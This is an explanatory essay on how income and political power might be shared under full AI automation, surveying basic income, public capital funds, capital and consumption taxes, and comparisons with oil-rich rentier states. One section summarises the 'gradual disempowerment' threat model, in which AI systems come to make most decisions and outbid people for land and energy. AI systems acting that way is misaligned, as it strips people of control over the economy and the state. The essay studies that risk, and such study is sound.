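Most households own too little to live on without wages, but a much richer society could support them with a small share of its income. If full automation raised an economy's output from 100 to 1,000, a 10% tax would bring in 100, as much as the whole economy produces now, and leave 900 for the owners of the machines. Shared equally, the tax revenue would give everyone today's average income, which is more than most people have because a few very high incomes pull the average up.

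Private generosity alone might prevent starvation. The world produces a little over $100 trillion a year. If output grew tenfold, 1% of it would be about $1,250 a year, or $3.40 a day, for each of 8 billion people. That is barely enough to survive on at today's prices, but a small group of very rich donors could pay it with little sacrifice.

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in some ways. Governments now have to let people keep much of what they earn, or fewer would work hard and start companies. That reason to limit taxes disappears once machines do the work. People also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But they say this holds only "as long as democracy lasts."

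*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) concludes that if wages fall a long way, only benefits or widely held capital can prevent mass misery. Somebody has to arrange either one, so the dispute depends on whether the people who hold the wealth would agree to share it or could be made to. When Khosla said in July 2026 that abundance depends on politics, he linked to his 2024 essay on whether AI leads to dystopia or utopia. Lichtenberg understands Khosla to mean that inventing the technology and finding the political will to share its benefits are separate problems.

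### How people could lose their influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people might lose the political contest without anyone seizing power. They hypothesize that people would gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

One argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people partly because neither can run without them. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and he can pay for it because someone pays him for his own work. Workers can strike and customers can boycott. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and they built schools and extended political rights partly for that reason. Even a dictator depends on police who could refuse his orders.

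This need gives people bargaining power, because they can get better terms by withholding something an employer or government wants. Full automation would remove much of that power. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who has machines to do the work, and people without wages have little spending to withhold. Governments would tax the owners of AI instead of workers. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts. Citizens might still vote, but a government would risk less by ignoring the result.

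Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. If AI systems also write and spread ideas, a harmful ideology could survive despite the damage it does to people.

Losses in one area then make losses in the others more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If they win looser rules and public approval, they can replace more workers and have more to spend. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human managers may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fall behind its neighbors.

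The argument also applies to the transfer itself. A government funded by its citizens' taxes depends on them, but if it pays citizens out of AI profits, they depend on it. It could then threaten to stop paying its critics. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution would move the problem from the economy to the state, just as people were losing their influence over it.

In the mildest version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous through dividends or benefits while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. This is compatible with everything Andreessen predicts. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

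It is less certain that people are protected now because they are useful. Retired people do no paid work and fight no wars, yet democracies spend heavily on them, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Under full automation nearly everyone would be in their position, so nearly every voter would want similar payments. But today's pensioners live in countries that still need younger citizens, so their pensions don't prove that votes alone would protect people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different assumption, that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Unrest or a political backlash could interrupt that progress while people still had some influence.

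### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from resources such as oil, which require few of their citizens to work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to this oil wealth. They argue that powerful institutions invest in people who bring them revenue or can threaten their power, and that labor-replacing AI would weaken both motives.

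Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If taxes on AI companies reached a similar share of revenue, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

But rentier states vary widely in how they treat their people. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing the use of AI, wrongly puts Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births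 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to whether the rulers feared a revolt. If they are right, people who aren't needed for production can still win a share, provided they pose enough of a threat. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced surveillance and cheap armed drones. They add that a ruler who gives in can change his mind once the threat has passed.

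Research on more countries gives the comparison some support. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, raises the risk of violent conflict in poorer countries. Haber and Menaldo had challenged the link between oil and a lack of democracy in 2011, after finding no resource curse in data from 1800 to 2006. Andersen and Ross reply that this may be right for the years before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly held back democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the oil money until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries began to capture it themselves. This timing strengthens the comparison with AI, because the harm appeared when rulers gained an income that didn't depend on taxing their people.

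Norway avoided the resource curse and saved its oil money in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service and little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already highly democratic did not. The comparison with oil is therefore more worrying for people under dictators than for people in established democracies.

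Even Norway's example doesn't show what a democracy would do under full automation. Its government gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, run ministries and serve in the army. Oil may also run out, which gives oil states a reason to train people for other work, but AI gives a government no such reason.

### What voters might do

A democracy would begin the transition with laws, courts and a majority of voters who stood to gain from the transfer. Governments in rich countries already collect about a third of national income in taxes, so they could easily take 10%, although they would have to collect much more of it from capital than they do now.

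Voters don't always choose what would make them richer. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why people who would gain financially from redistribution often vote for right-wing populists, and looks for an explanation in what work gives them besides pay. People who want their jobs back may not campaign for government payments.

Basic income has already met political resistance in the United States. *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (Smith, 2026) reports that a California city gave more than 100 low-income residents cash for two years, and that cities in 35 states followed. Republicans then tried to ban the programs. But that resistance arose while most people could earn a living, so it is a poor guide to what voters would demand if wages collapsed.

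*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. This would at least keep ownership with humans, but it wouldn't stop a few people from owning all of these companies.

Trammell and Patel think ordinary people might keep real power even if nobody needed their work, because the ability to do damage is also a source of power. They suggest a society could deliberately give people enough power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world, much as people now go to the gym because their work no longer keeps them fit. They don't explain how a society would do this. Their example of destructive power is a worker who threatens to release a virus, and a society full of such people would be dangerous for everyone.

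### Basic income or a share of the machines

Andreessen rejected universal basic income in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, four months after his essay on AI. According to Landymore, he wrote that a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals." He objects to the dependence, not the cost, and his objection resembles Kulveit and colleagues' worry about a state that feeds everyone.

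In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) derive the condition under which all national income would go to the owners of capital as an economy approached full automation. In their November 2024 draft, they favor a tax-funded "basic income" to soften the consequences. Their result concerns what such a payment could achieve, so it doesn't settle whether anyone would enact it.

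According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), how well a basic income worked would depend on what paid for it and how fast it grew. A payment of $20,000 is 40% of an average income of $50,000. If average income grew tenfold and the payment stayed the same, it would be only 4%. The payment would still buy as much if prices held steady, but recipients could lose out when competing with richer people for land. Owners would have a reason to lobby against raising it.

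Growiec and colleagues also doubt that a "token tax" on the use of AI models could pay for a basic income in the long run. In their model, software is easy to copy, so the hardware it runs on eventually becomes the scarce resource, and almost all income goes to the owners of computers and robots. A tax on AI services would then raise little revenue.

Growiec and colleagues see more promise in universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. If nearly all of the 1,000 in the earlier example came from capital, a public fund that owned a tenth of that capital would receive about 100, as much as the 10% tax would raise. People wouldn't be allowed to sell their stakes, because those who needed cash would sell and ownership would become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues say the payments would grow automatically with the capital stock, but that is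 true only if the public's share stays constant. A fund that paid out everything it earned would shrink relative to private owners who reinvested, unless it kept receiving new shares.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once championed basic income but now favors "collective ownership" of aspects of AI, according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, which summarizes a May 2026 *Washington Post* article. One reason to prefer ownership, according to LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution*, is that a basic income can help people who lose their jobs but leaves control over the technology concentrated.

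Ownership might also restore some bargaining power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services with rebates, and also looks for a way to give people leverage like workers' ability to withhold their labor. Owning compute could provide that leverage if people were free to switch theirs off. One household's share would be too small for anyone to miss, so households would have to act together, as workers do in a union. They would not have this power if the government managed a fund for them, though they would still receive money.

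### The dispute over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel call a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They would also tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones. People would have spent about half of what they leave behind had they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

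The tax has to be global because capital can move. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If he earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in the other country, he will have twice as much there as in the first after around a decade. If he earns 100%, it takes a year. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's because they wouldn't need local workers. Other countries can now punish a tax haven at little cost to themselves, but a haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow them all.

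Albrecht argues that even a perfectly enforced global tax would hurt workers for as long as the economy needed them. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If governments take half the return, machines have to yield 10% before tax. People spend more and invest less until machines are scarce enough to yield that much. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall, while savers still earn their 5%. On these assumptions, giving workers the revenue wouldn't fully compensate them in the long run, because the economy would produce less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax reduces investment.

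This objection weakens as the economy nears full automation. In Restrepo's model, where compute can do everything people do, total wages don't depend on the amount of compute, so a tax that reduced compute wouldn't lower them. Returns could also be far higher than savers require. If investment in machines returned 50% a year, a 20% tax on that return would leave 40%, well above the 3% to 5% that Albrecht thinks savers need, so people would keep investing. Trammell and Patel accept, though, that the tax would slow growth.

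Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades before that point, so both sides could be right about different periods. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (2024) supports this reading. In its model, policy follows what workers would vote for, which is lower capital taxes during the transition and higher ones in the long run.

Preventing extreme inequality is also harder than giving everyone an income, and only the income is needed to answer the distribution objection. Trammell and Patel dismiss taxes on land and other natural resources as too small to contain inequality, because these resources earn only about 5% of world income. But 5% of an economy ten times as large as today's would equal half of current world output. Land also can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply.

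Both sides also discuss a consumption tax. If owners invested 600 of the economy's 1,000 and total consumption was 400, a 25% tax on consumption would raise the 100 needed for the transfer. In a January 2026 addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel say that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital alone. It would still let ownership become completely concentrated, so it would protect people's incomes but not their political power.

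*Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes while they still have a reason to care about citizens, but a heavy capital tax now could lower wages. Legislators could pass a law today that raised the tax only as labor's share of income fell, though a later government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal it. Alternatively, a government could start buying shares for a public fund while voters still had bargaining power. Land or consumption taxes could pay for the shares without reducing the return on new machines, but voters would have to accept those taxes years before they knew whether they would need the fund.
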